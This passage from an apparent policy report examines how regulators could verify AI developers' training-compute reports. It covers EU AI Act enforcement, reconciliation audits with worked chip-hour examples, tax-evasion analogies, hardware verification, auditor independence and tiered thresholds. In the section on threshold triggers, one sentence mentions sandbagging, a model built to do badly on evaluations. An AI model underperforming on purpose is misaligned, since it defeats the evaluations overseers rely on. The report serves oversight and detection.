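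However, the AI Office can order corrective steps as well as impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The measures the Commission can request include withdrawing a model from the market, according to its guidelines. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can also designate the model without a notification, and the developer's safety duties apply from the day the model met the condition. A developer that hides a model for a year could therefore be held responsible for other breaches throughout that year.

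A penalty can apply only if the rule requires the compute figure and the list of providers, which the federal FRONTIER Act would not do.

Employees are the most likely to notice a false report. The AI Office now has a channel for them, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can write to a secure inbox in any EU language, follow the progress of their report and answer questions without revealing their identity. The office also has a general complaints tool, but it requires a name and does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

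When only a handful of people know a model's total compute, the details in an anonymous tip may reveal who sent it, so employees also need legal protection against dismissal and lawsuits. A rule should extend that protection to contractors and the staff of compute providers, and state that it covers reports of false or missing compute figures. The rule should also override confidentiality agreements, which might otherwise stop an engineer from showing a regulator the logs.

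Honest errors are probably more common than deliberate misreporting. A developer may forget a small cloud contract, miscount multiply-and-add steps or misjudge its utilisation. A standard form, a fixed method and a duty to update can prevent or reveal many of these mistakes. They also help a regulator judge intent, because a developer that corrected its estimate before any investigation has a better claim to honesty than one that didn't.

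Developers also object that the figures are trade secrets. A competitor could indeed learn a lot about Tarnbeck's strategy from its model's size and its plans for the next six months. That is a reason not to publish the figures, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator. The EU's restrictions on who sees each item address most of this concern, provided that officials obey them.

The objection that I would expect security officials to press hardest is about espionage.

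A central file would hold the plans of up to 15 leading developers, the locations of their largest clusters and, under the BIS proposal, descriptions of how they protect their models' weights. By breaking into that file, a foreign intelligence service could get information it would otherwise have to steal from each company separately. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Under its draft, companies would send their first notification by email. The EU also gives developers an email address for notifications, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

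A regulator can reduce this risk by collecting less. It needs Tarnbeck's total, job list and provider names, but it does not need the building's security plans in the same database. It could also leave the detailed logs with the developer, as the EU's code does with its form, and inspect them only when something looks wrong.

A developer that keeps its own records could alter them before an inspection. The code requires developers to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model's release and to protect them from unintended changes, but this does little to prevent deliberate edits. A developer could file a cryptographic hash of its logs with each report. The hash is a short code calculated from the logs, so it would no longer match if anyone edited them, and anyone who stole it could not reconstruct the logs from it. Some risk of theft would remain, because even a short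 list of totals and plans is valuable to a thief.

### What developers disclose now

Developers publish little about their training compute, and some publish less than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

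Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. Individual companies' answers are better evidence. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, but in 2025 it disclosed nothing about its providers, although by then it was renting from several companies. In 2025, Meta disclosed the type of chip it used but not the number.

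Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute. It also notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time. Meta had been much more open about Llama 3.1, whose chip count is public.

A developer that doesn't publish its compute figures may still give them to regulators. The Commission may hold unpublished compute estimates for many models. It can also demand more information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

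Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other about copyright and training data. Neither description mentions training compute. The data requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. That is a large number a year after the duty began, but some of these companies may not have broken the law, since developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

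No late or disputed compute notification appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the Commission keeps the information it receives confidential. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list does not have to show when each developer notified the Commission or how much compute it reported.

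## Audit reports against independent records

An auditor checks a developer's report mainly by comparing it with third-party records and explaining any differences, a process called reconciliation. Tax authorities have long done this with people's incomes, and economists have measured how well it works. No regulator appears to have published such an audit for training compute, but researchers have worked out much of the procedure.

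### From a list of chips to an unexplained remainder

The audit has five steps:

1. List all the hardware available to the developer during the period, rented and owned.
2. Calculate its capacity in chip-hours and operations.
3. Subtract the uses the developer can document, apart from its declared training runs.
4. Compare what is left with the declared runs.
5. Investigate whatever remains unexplained.

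In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose much the same method for treaties between states. They use "compute accounting" in a wider sense than cloud providers do. The auditor estimates how much computing took place and also checks that declared uses add up to nearly all of it. If they do, the developer had too little computing left over for a large secret run on that hardware.

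The hardware list matters most because any cluster missing from the list is left out of the compute total. An auditor should build the list from several sources, such as cloud contracts, chip purchases in the company's accounts, electricity contracts and a chip registry if one exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 H100s, owns another 20,000, and uses all of them for 120 days. It declares one training run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just below a reporting threshold of 10^26.

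| Hardware | Chip-hours | Capacity at 34% utilisation | Outside record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 rented H100s | 86.4 million | 1.05 × 10^26 | Provider's invoices |
| 20,000 owned H100s | 57.6 million | 0.70 × 10^26 | None |
| **Total** | **144.0 million** | **1.74 × 10^26** | **60% of capacity** |

A regulator with only the provider's invoices would calculate that the developer had enough compute for 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The declared run would use all but 0.15 × 10^26 of that, and a few experiments could easily account for the rest. Including the owned chips raises the remainder to 0.84 × 10^26, which is enough for a second run nearly as large as the first, or for the declared run to have been nearly twice as large as reported.

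The auditor now asks what else the chips were used for. This is easier to work out in chip-hours, because invoices and job logs use that unit.

| Use | Evidence | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run | Training logs | 74.3 million |
| Answering users' requests | Request logs | 36.0 million |
| Small experiments | Job logs | 14.4 million |
| Repairs and idle time | Maintenance records | 7.2 million |
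| Unexplained | None | 12.1 million |
| **Total** | | **144.0 million** |

The developer has accounted for 92% of its hardware's time. The remaining 8% is 12.1 million chip-hours, which at 34% utilisation come to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If those operations were part of the declared run, its true total would be about 1.05 × 10^26, and the developer should have reported it.

In this case even 8.3 million unexplained chip-hours, less than 6% of the total, would be enough to cross the threshold. The closer a declared run is to the threshold, the smaller the gap an auditor can accept, so a rule should not set one percentage for every developer. Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin because a developer could hide small amounts of computing on both known and secret chips, and the combined amount might be large.

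The gap could have an innocent explanation. If the declared run achieved 30% utilisation instead of 34%, it needed 84.3 million chip-hours, and only about 2 million remain unexplained. The developer may also have used the time to generate synthetic data, which only some rules count towards the total.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in stages. The auditor would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific gap. If that failed, the authority could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in the use of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. Here the training logs would probably resolve the finding, since they show how long each step took.

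### The utilisation figure can hide a run

If an auditor assumes 34% utilisation, a more efficient developer can hide computation. At 50% utilisation, the declared run takes only 50.6 million chip-hours. The developer could claim it took 74.3 million and use the nearly 24 million left over for another 4.2 × 10^25 operations.

Baker and colleagues therefore want the auditor to assume a high rate, noting that about 50% is already common in training. But a high assumption creates false alarms. An honest developer that achieved 34% would appear to have 36 million unexplained chip-hours, a quarter of its capacity. To address this, they propose using the best rate achievable in practice for that type of work and offering technical help to developers that fall short of it.

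An auditor with access to the developer's logs can avoid most of this problem by measuring the rate. The auditor could run a short piece of the training code on the same chips and check whether the speed matches the logs. The auditor would then need the assumed figure only for a first screen.

### What the tax studies found

Income tax is a good test of this design because employers and banks report some income to the tax authority, and only the taxpayer reports the rest. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them, chosen at random, and found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties but substantial evasion on self-reported income. The next year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had no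 effect on third-party-reported income.

Rented chips are like wages because a third party records their use, while owned chips are like cash earnings. The Danish result suggests that most developers will report rented chips honestly if the provider issues an invoice, with little further effort from auditors. Auditors should therefore spend most of their time on the developer's own buildings, where 57.6 million of the chip-hours in the example have no invoice.

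A study from Ecuador is less encouraging, and its third-party records were incomplete, as such records are for compute. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) followed almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority sent in 2011 and 2012, asking firms to correct their returns because customers, banks and card companies had reported more revenue than the firms had declared.

Between 11% and 19% of the firms did so, depending on the tax year. Some e-mails never arrived, but most firms simply didn't respond, and those with large discrepancies were no more likely to respond than those with small ones. The authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, but it had e-mailed the notices to save money.

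The firms that did raise their revenue figures also raised their costs. When the notice included the authority's own figure, they added 93 cents of revenue for each dollar of discrepancy. But they also claimed another 96 cents of costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed. They most often put the new costs on a line called "Other Administrative Costs". Carrillo and colleagues doubt that many of these changes were honest corrections, partly because 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue.

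A developer could respond to an invoice in the same way, by admitting the chip-hours but saying it used them for something other than training, most conveniently inference. Suppose the request logs in the example show 16 trillion tokens, processed by a model with 400 billion weights. That takes about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 36 million chip-hours at 10% utilisation but only 18 million at 20%. A developer that achieved 20% and claimed 10% would have 18 million chip-hours left over, enough for 2.2 × 10^25 training operations at 34% utilisation.

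So auditors have to test the subtractions as carefully as the declared run. Carrillo and colleagues similarly conclude that when third parties report only part of a firm's costs, a tax authority cannot tell real costs from false ones without a full audit.

The Ecuadorian notices also suggest that a regulator should get a developer's full list of hardware before showing it its providers' invoices. Of the firms that amended their returns after seeing the authority's figure for their revenue, 36% matched it exactly, although it was only a lower bound. A developer that sees the invoices first is likely to submit a report that agrees with them and leaves out everything else. Withholding the figure isn't enough by itself. Firms that did not see it corrected only 36 cents per dollar, so the authority still had to follow up.

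### Limits of the tax comparison

An employer reports the amount of money the tax authority needs to know, while a compute provider reports only chip-hours, not the training compute itself. Even an accurate invoice therefore leaves more room for dispute than a payslip.

Third parties report most income in Denmark, whereas three of the five leading AI developers mainly use their own or a parent company's chips. The Danish result is strong evidence about what third parties report, but it doesn't show much about how a system performs when they leave so much unreported.

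A tax authority has to choose a sample to audit, but a compute regulator with 15 companies could audit all of them every year. The regulator would have too few developers, however, to run a 40,000-participant experiment to learn how much its audits miss.

Late discovery is also a bigger problem for compute than for tax. A tax authority can collect unpaid tax with interest, but a regulator that uncovers a training run a year later cannot undo it, and the developer may already have published the weights, so at least part of the audit should happen during the run.

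### Who can audit, and what they may ask for

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Mondaq reports that the office can proceed to its own evaluation if a developer's answers are insufficient.

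The published topics of the office's first requests, made in late August, were safety and copyright, not training compute. A Commission spokesman declined to name the recipients, and such requests can precede a formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

It is unclear how firmly the office insisted on answers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq doesn't say whether the same applies to general-purpose models.

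The Commission's later activity has also concerned safety. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Compute may have been discussed privately, since the European Commission says the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them during the year before enforcement began.

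The office could ask for a compute figure, because the AI Act requires developers to record one. Its other powers would help less with checking that figure. Testing a finished model gives only a vague idea of how many operations went into it, because the tests measure what the model can do. Source code can show the training method and number format, but an auditor would also need to know how many chips ran the code and for how long.

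These accounts describe powers over AI developers but no equivalent power to demand a cloud company's invoices. The office could ask the developer for its copies and then ask the cloud company to confirm them, but the cloud company might refuse.

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. Compute reporting is not among the law's main duties, so auditors will probably have no compute total to check. A developer that wrongly claims to be below the threshold would not hire an auditor. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has the same weakness.

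California's auditor registry identifies the auditors, which can help a regulator spot conflicts of interest. But the state's SB 53 gives registered auditors no compute figure to verify.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act had developed robust spot checks, meaning random inspections. That still seems true for compute. To let auditors reconcile reports with independent records, a rule would have to require providers to confirm a customer's usage to the auditor, and would have to give the auditor access to the developer's job logs and data centres.

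### Technical proof of what the chips did

Some of the missing evidence could come from the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed design, which works like this:

1. The chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
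3. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript.
4. The inspector and the developer check that training according to the transcript really would produce those weights.
5. Governments track chip sales, so that a developer cannot keep a secret stock.

Inspectors who select chips at random need to check only a small number of them. The 12.1 million unexplained chip-hours in the worked example are equivalent to 4,200 of the 50,000 chips running for the whole period. If each of those 4,200 chips had kept a snapshot from a hidden run, an inspector who checked 53 of the 50,000 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one snapshot.

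Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems, not a finished system. The design depends on security features that many chips already sold lack, and governments may be unable to add those features or even find the chips. Those older chips limit how small a training run the system could reliably detect.

Baker and colleagues survey a wider set of methods. In 2025 they judged that methods that rely on chips or attached devices could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with little preparation. The readiness column below is based on their assessment and the 2026 tests of workload classifiers.

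| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage logs | A particular chip made the record, and nobody changed it later | That the list of chips is complete | Components exist, but are not secure enough yet |
| Weight snapshots on the chip | The chip worked on a particular model | Anything about chips without the feature | Design only |
| Confidential computing | An agreed program produced the result from the data supplied | That the developer supplied all the data | In use, with doubtful security |
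| Re-running part of the training | The declared code and data produce the declared weights | That there were no other runs | Research |
| Power data | The chips were busy | Which model they worked on | Meters are ordinary; estimating operations is research |
| Site inspection | The chips were there that day | What they did before | Ready |
| Staff interviews | The report agrees or conflicts with what employees know | Anything employees don't know or won't disclose | Ready |

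**Signed logs** rely on secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software. That software can sign each record with a secret key inside the chip. Editing a record would then invalidate its signature, but a developer might tamper with the chip itself, so inspectors would still have to examine some of the hardware.

**Confidential computing** lets a developer prove something about its data without handing the data over. The developer and the auditor agree on a program, the developer supplies its encrypted code and logs, and the chip returns a signed answer. For compute reporting, the answer could be just the number of operations. NVIDIA, Google and others have built or announced versions, and Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used the technology for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. They expect that skilled attackers could break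 the current versions.

**Re-running** a sample is expensive but affordable. Repeating 1% of the declared run in the example would take about 743,000 chip-hours, or a month on 1,000 H100s, and cost about $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. The auditor should choose which parts to repeat after the developer has handed over its records, so that the developer can't prepare those parts in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes partial re-running as one way to show that chips did permitted work and not a forbidden training run.

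Power data can expose a developer that falsely claims its own chips were idle. At about 1.45 kilowatts per H100, the 20,000 owned chips would use about 84 million kilowatt-hours in 120 days. A bill close to that amount means the chips were working. Estimating the number of operations from the bill is much harder, and even the outside temperature can affect the result. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

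**Site inspection** is the simplest method. The 20,000 H100s would fill 2,500 servers, which a team could count and compare with purchase records. Baker and colleagues suggest also looking for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could save a great deal of work by skipping sites too small for a large run. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may let developers combine such sites.

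Interviews work best when there is a specific claim to check. Baker and colleagues describe showing an engineer only the part of the report about her own work and asking whether it is accurate. An auditor could ask the person who scheduled jobs on the company's own cluster whether 5,000 chips really spent four months on small experiments. One honest answer might be more useful than any of the hardware methods, although a company could limit what each employee knows.

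Most of the advanced methods are designed to catch a government that is trying to deceive another government. A regulator that audits a company in its own country can demand logs under threat of prosecution and send inspectors without negotiating a treaty. It could begin with invoices, job logs, electricity bills, site visits and interviews, and add the hardware methods as they mature. The hardware methods would be most useful for chips the company owns.

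### Auditor independence and collusion

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would choose and pay their own auditors, so they could replace one that asks too many questions. With perhaps 15 companies in the market, one client could provide much of an auditor's income, which makes the pressure to please clients stronger than in ordinary financial auditing. Independent auditors are also scarce, because many of the people who can read a frontier lab's training logs have worked at such a lab.

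It would be safer for the regulator to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. The auditor should hold no shares in the developer or its main providers and sell them no other services. The regulator could also repeat a few audits with its own staff, which would give every auditor a reason to be careful. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can leak secrets and concentrate power, so an auditor that sees several competitors' logs needs strict limits on what it keeps.

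The auditor should get invoices directly from the provider, because a developer that supplies the copies can leave one out. If the provider has also invested in the developer, the auditor should look for records from companies without a stake, such as the electricity supplier or the firm that sold the chips.

The developer and the provider would each have to hide about $24 million in their accounts to conceal the example's 12.1 million chip-hours with a false invoice. A developer that used its own chips would not need an outside accomplice to conceal the chip-hours.

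Some companies, such as Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, so an auditor may have only the company's word for a chip's peak speed. Baker and colleagues point out that a vendor might understate the speed to help a developer, and suggest comparing the chip with known ones. The auditor could also run a standard test program on a few chips.

A duty to report discrepancies would make it easier to decide who was responsible. Baker and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines before an outside inspector does. If the provider reports it, the developer probably acted alone. If an auditor finds a large false entry that the provider should have noticed, the regulator has good reason to investigate the provider too.

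## Set thresholds that leave fewer gaps

A threshold determines which training runs someone has to record, report or open to an auditor. Many of the gaps described so far arise because a rule uses one number, measured in one way, for all three purposes.

### What each kind of trigger misses

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per model | 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 | Large models, whoever owns the hardware | A developer with several models just below the threshold |
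| Capacity of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110 | Large sites, before any training starts | Long runs on smaller clusters |
| Rate of use | A file on any customer that rents 38,000 H100s | Large rentals, from the first day | Owned chips; rentals from several providers at once |
| A developer's total compute | None of the rules covered here | Split runs; mixtures of owned and rented chips | Whether the compute went into one model, several or none |
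| Revenue or spending | $500 million in revenue in California and New York | Companies that can afford the duty | With a revenue test, well-funded start-ups that have few sales |
| Measured capability | The European Commission's power to designate a model | Capable models that took little compute | Everything before the model exists |

The US export rule's trigger of 12 million TPP is also based on capacity, but it applies to the chips one customer can use rather than to a whole site.

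*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024; not the similarly titled Commission study) explains why capability works badly as a first test, even though it is closer than compute to what governments worry about. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and good evaluations take a lot of work. A developer can also choose flattering tests, or build a model to do badly on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

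Heim and Koessler suggest two principles for matching thresholds to duties: a crude measure should trigger only duties that are easy to meet, and a strict duty should have a high threshold. A single threshold for every duty can't follow both. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a cloud company that supplies a third of a run's compute doesn't have to keep any records of the run, but with a threshold of 10^25, dozens of models need an annual audit.

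### A design with three tiers

The table shows one possible design, which converts operations into chip-hours at 34% utilisation. A real rule should include a published conversion for each type of chip so that providers don't pick their own.

| Tier | Threshold | What counts | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Chip time worth 10^25 operations in 12 months, about 8.3 million H100-hours | Everything one customer runs with one provider, or one owner runs on its own chips | Providers keep bills and customer identities; owners keep job logs; both produce them on request |
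| Report | 10^26 training operations, in one model or in 12 months | All training by a developer and its affiliates, on any hardware | The developer files a report |
| Audit | Chip time worth 10^27 operations in 12 months, or 10^26 on the developer's own chips | All computing by a company that trains general-purpose models | An auditor reconciles the records every year |

A customer reaches the record threshold by renting about 940 H100s for a year. A customer below the threshold could perform at most 5.9 × 10^25 operations, even running its chips at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so it cannot have completed a 10^26 run with that provider. A developer would need to split such a run across 11 providers at 34% utilisation, or seven at 50%, to keep it out of every provider's records.

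The reporting threshold applies to a developer's total training compute as well as to each model. A developer that trains four models in one year, using 3 × 10^25 operations for each, has to report all four. This removes most of the benefit of claiming that one large run was several smaller ones, which a provider usually cannot disprove.

The audit threshold counts chip time, whatever the developer says it used the chips for. If it depended on reported training compute, a developer could avoid the audit by understating the figure the audit is meant to check. The threshold is lower for owned chips because, as the Danish tax study suggests, misreporting is most likely where no outside record exists. The regulator should also audit a few developers below the threshold at random, or companies will learn to stay just under it.

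*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) describes a 2024 US proposal for tiers with much heavier duties. Developers of smaller models would register in advance and run benchmark tests, while developers of larger ones would submit a safety plan and need a permit before training. The design above requires only information, so a legislature could adopt it without deciding whether to require licenses.

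### Adding up affiliates, providers and months

The totals need three rules for addition, because each missing rule offers an easy way to stay small.

A developer's compute total should include training by every company under the same control and by any contractor working on the developer's behalf. The federal FRONTIER Act would already combine affiliates' revenue and AI spending over 36 months. Its drafters could treat compute the same way.

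Only the developer can add up all the compute it rents and owns, so the reporting threshold has to apply to the developer. A provider can add up compute only across its own sites and the accounts it knows belong to one customer, so the record threshold is low to allow for compute the provider cannot see.

The 12-month threshold should apply to any 12 consecutive months. Suppose a run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations starts on November 16 and lasts 90 days. Under a calendar-year rule, about half would fall in each year, and neither half would be reportable. The threshold for a single model should have no time limit, because a cluster of 8,000 H100s needs about 430 days to reach 10^26 operations and never exceeds 8.5 × 10^25 in 12 months.

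### The owned cluster and the split run

Two earlier examples did not set off most of the existing triggers. In one, a developer trains on 20,000 of its own H100s. In the other, a developer rents 13,000 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days.

| Trigger | 20,000 owned H100s | Three rentals of 13,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Missed, at a fifth of the threshold | Missed at every site |
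| Provider's file on customers with 38,000 H100s | Missed, because there is no provider | Missed by all three |
| 10^26 operations with one provider | Missed, because there is no provider | Missed; each sees 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Revenue above $500 million | Depends on the developer's sales | Depends on the developer's sales |
| Record threshold | Caught after 17 days, in the owner's own logs | Caught after 27 days, by all three providers |
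| Reporting threshold | Caught when the total reaches 10^26, on day 172 | Caught when the total reaches 10^26, on day 89 |
| Audit threshold | Caught on day 172, through the lower line for owned chips | Missed, unless chosen at random |

The two dates given for the reporting threshold are the latest possible. A duty to report planned runs would move both to before training starts.

The design works better for the split run than for the owned cluster, because three outside companies have records that a regulator can check if it suspects a false report. The owned cluster produces no independent record of use, however low the threshold, so the regulator learns of it only if the developer reports honestly or an auditor finds the hardware. The lower audit threshold for owned chips is therefore the most important number in the table. It would also be the most contested, since 9,400 H100s running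 all year are enough to reach it.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI also names 22 that it believes took less but cannot confidently rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. Eight models have no numerical estimate.

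Many of these compute figures are estimated from test scores, because the developers did not publish enough to calculate them directly. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be below the threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025) give forecasts for later years in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training models that companies release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

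| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The first three columns of figures are running totals. Their ranges fit the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning built the model from data for those years, so this is a weak test.

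Newer evidence suggests that the forecasts may be somewhat high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and finds that companies released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. But the forecasts leave out models that developers use only internally, which a reporting rule should cover. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months, which is roughly what the median forecast for 2026 implies.

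### What a lower threshold would cost

The medians imply about 23 new models above 10^26 in 2027 and about 40 above 10^25. Lowering a reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore add about 17 reports that year.

BIS's estimate for its own survey works out to about 330 hours a year per company. Even if each model needed that much work, reporting 17 more would take about 5,600 hours across the industry, roughly a year's work for three full-time employees. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $17 million. If staff time costs $150 an hour, reporting the run would add about $50,000, or 0.3%.

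The number of companies would rise more slowly than the number of models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A developer that has set up logging for one model can reuse that setup for the next.

This change costs little if crossing the threshold only requires filing a report. In the EU, crossing it also brings risk assessments, model evaluations and cybersecurity duties, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating the cost of the EU's threshold.

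Still lower thresholds are harder to judge. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained four models above 10^25, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The real numbers at the lower levels were probably higher, because the database only includes models that are notable for reasons such as their cost or number of users. Pistillo and colleagues later gave a broader count of more than 200 models above 10^23.

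### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of these thresholds, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concludes that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

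Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. None of these links is exact, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend it as a first filter, because it is cheap to measure early and a developer can't easily cut its compute without making a worse model. They would then use evaluations to decide which safety measures a model needs.

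They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. That number is a reasonable way to choose which platforms to examine, even though a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous when it reaches it. Pistillo and colleagues take the same position on compute, as does *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions.

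Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. Hooker's criticism applies strongly to a law that treats a model as safe because it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It applies much less to a duty to keep records or file a report, where the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork. Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer from the AI developer Cohere that draws on Hooker's essay, lists external verification and early measurement among the advantages of compute as a metric.

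The dangerous model below the threshold is the harder problem for a reporting rule, and newer methods make it more likely.

### Better algorithms and reasoning models

Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found improvements in language-model algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Over three years, that is four doublings, or a factor of 16. If the rate had held, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

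Methods applied after pre-training add to this. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that these methods can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute. The reasoning models described earlier also use extra compute for each answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on governing AI after training, finds that none of the compute-threshold rules it reviewed attaches a duty to that compute. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length or tries each problem many times. This hundredfold reduction is well beyond the range Pistillo and colleagues give and would probably vary a lot between tasks, so it is better to treat it as a warning than as an average.

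For its list, Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the extra computing they do when answering raises those scores. An outsider can therefore no longer tell from a very capable reasoning model's performance whether its developer should have filed a report.

These changes have made part of Heim and Koessler's advice outdated. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, which could now leave out a large share of a model's total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that existing measures miss the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models.

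Their main argument has held up better. Leading developers adopt the same efficient methods as other developers and still have far more chips, so a compute filter still identifies the companies with the most capable models. *Beyond Training* also keeps thresholds as a useful "pre-screen" at the training stage. However, thresholds increasingly miss competent followers that reach last year's capabilities with a fraction of last year's compute.

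A reporting rule could keep its compute threshold and add two provisions. One would let the regulator demand a report on a smaller model that performs unusually well, much as the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The other would have developers report how much computing the model typically uses per answer, so that the regulator can compare models with similar training totals.

Another proposal is to regulate "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might then refer to 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because researchers have not agreed how to measure the adjustment. The change would also make third-party records less useful, since a cloud provider cannot know how efficient its customer's algorithms are.

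### Revising a threshold

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because models need less compute to reach the same capability. But they also let more small companies reach any given capability, which is a reason to raise the threshold, since the regulator may not be able to supervise them all. Cheaper chips are a reason only to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which brings more companies above a fixed threshold without making a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

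Legislatures have given the decision to different bodies:

- **The EU.** The EU AI Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when technology makes this necessary. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.
- **California.** SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.
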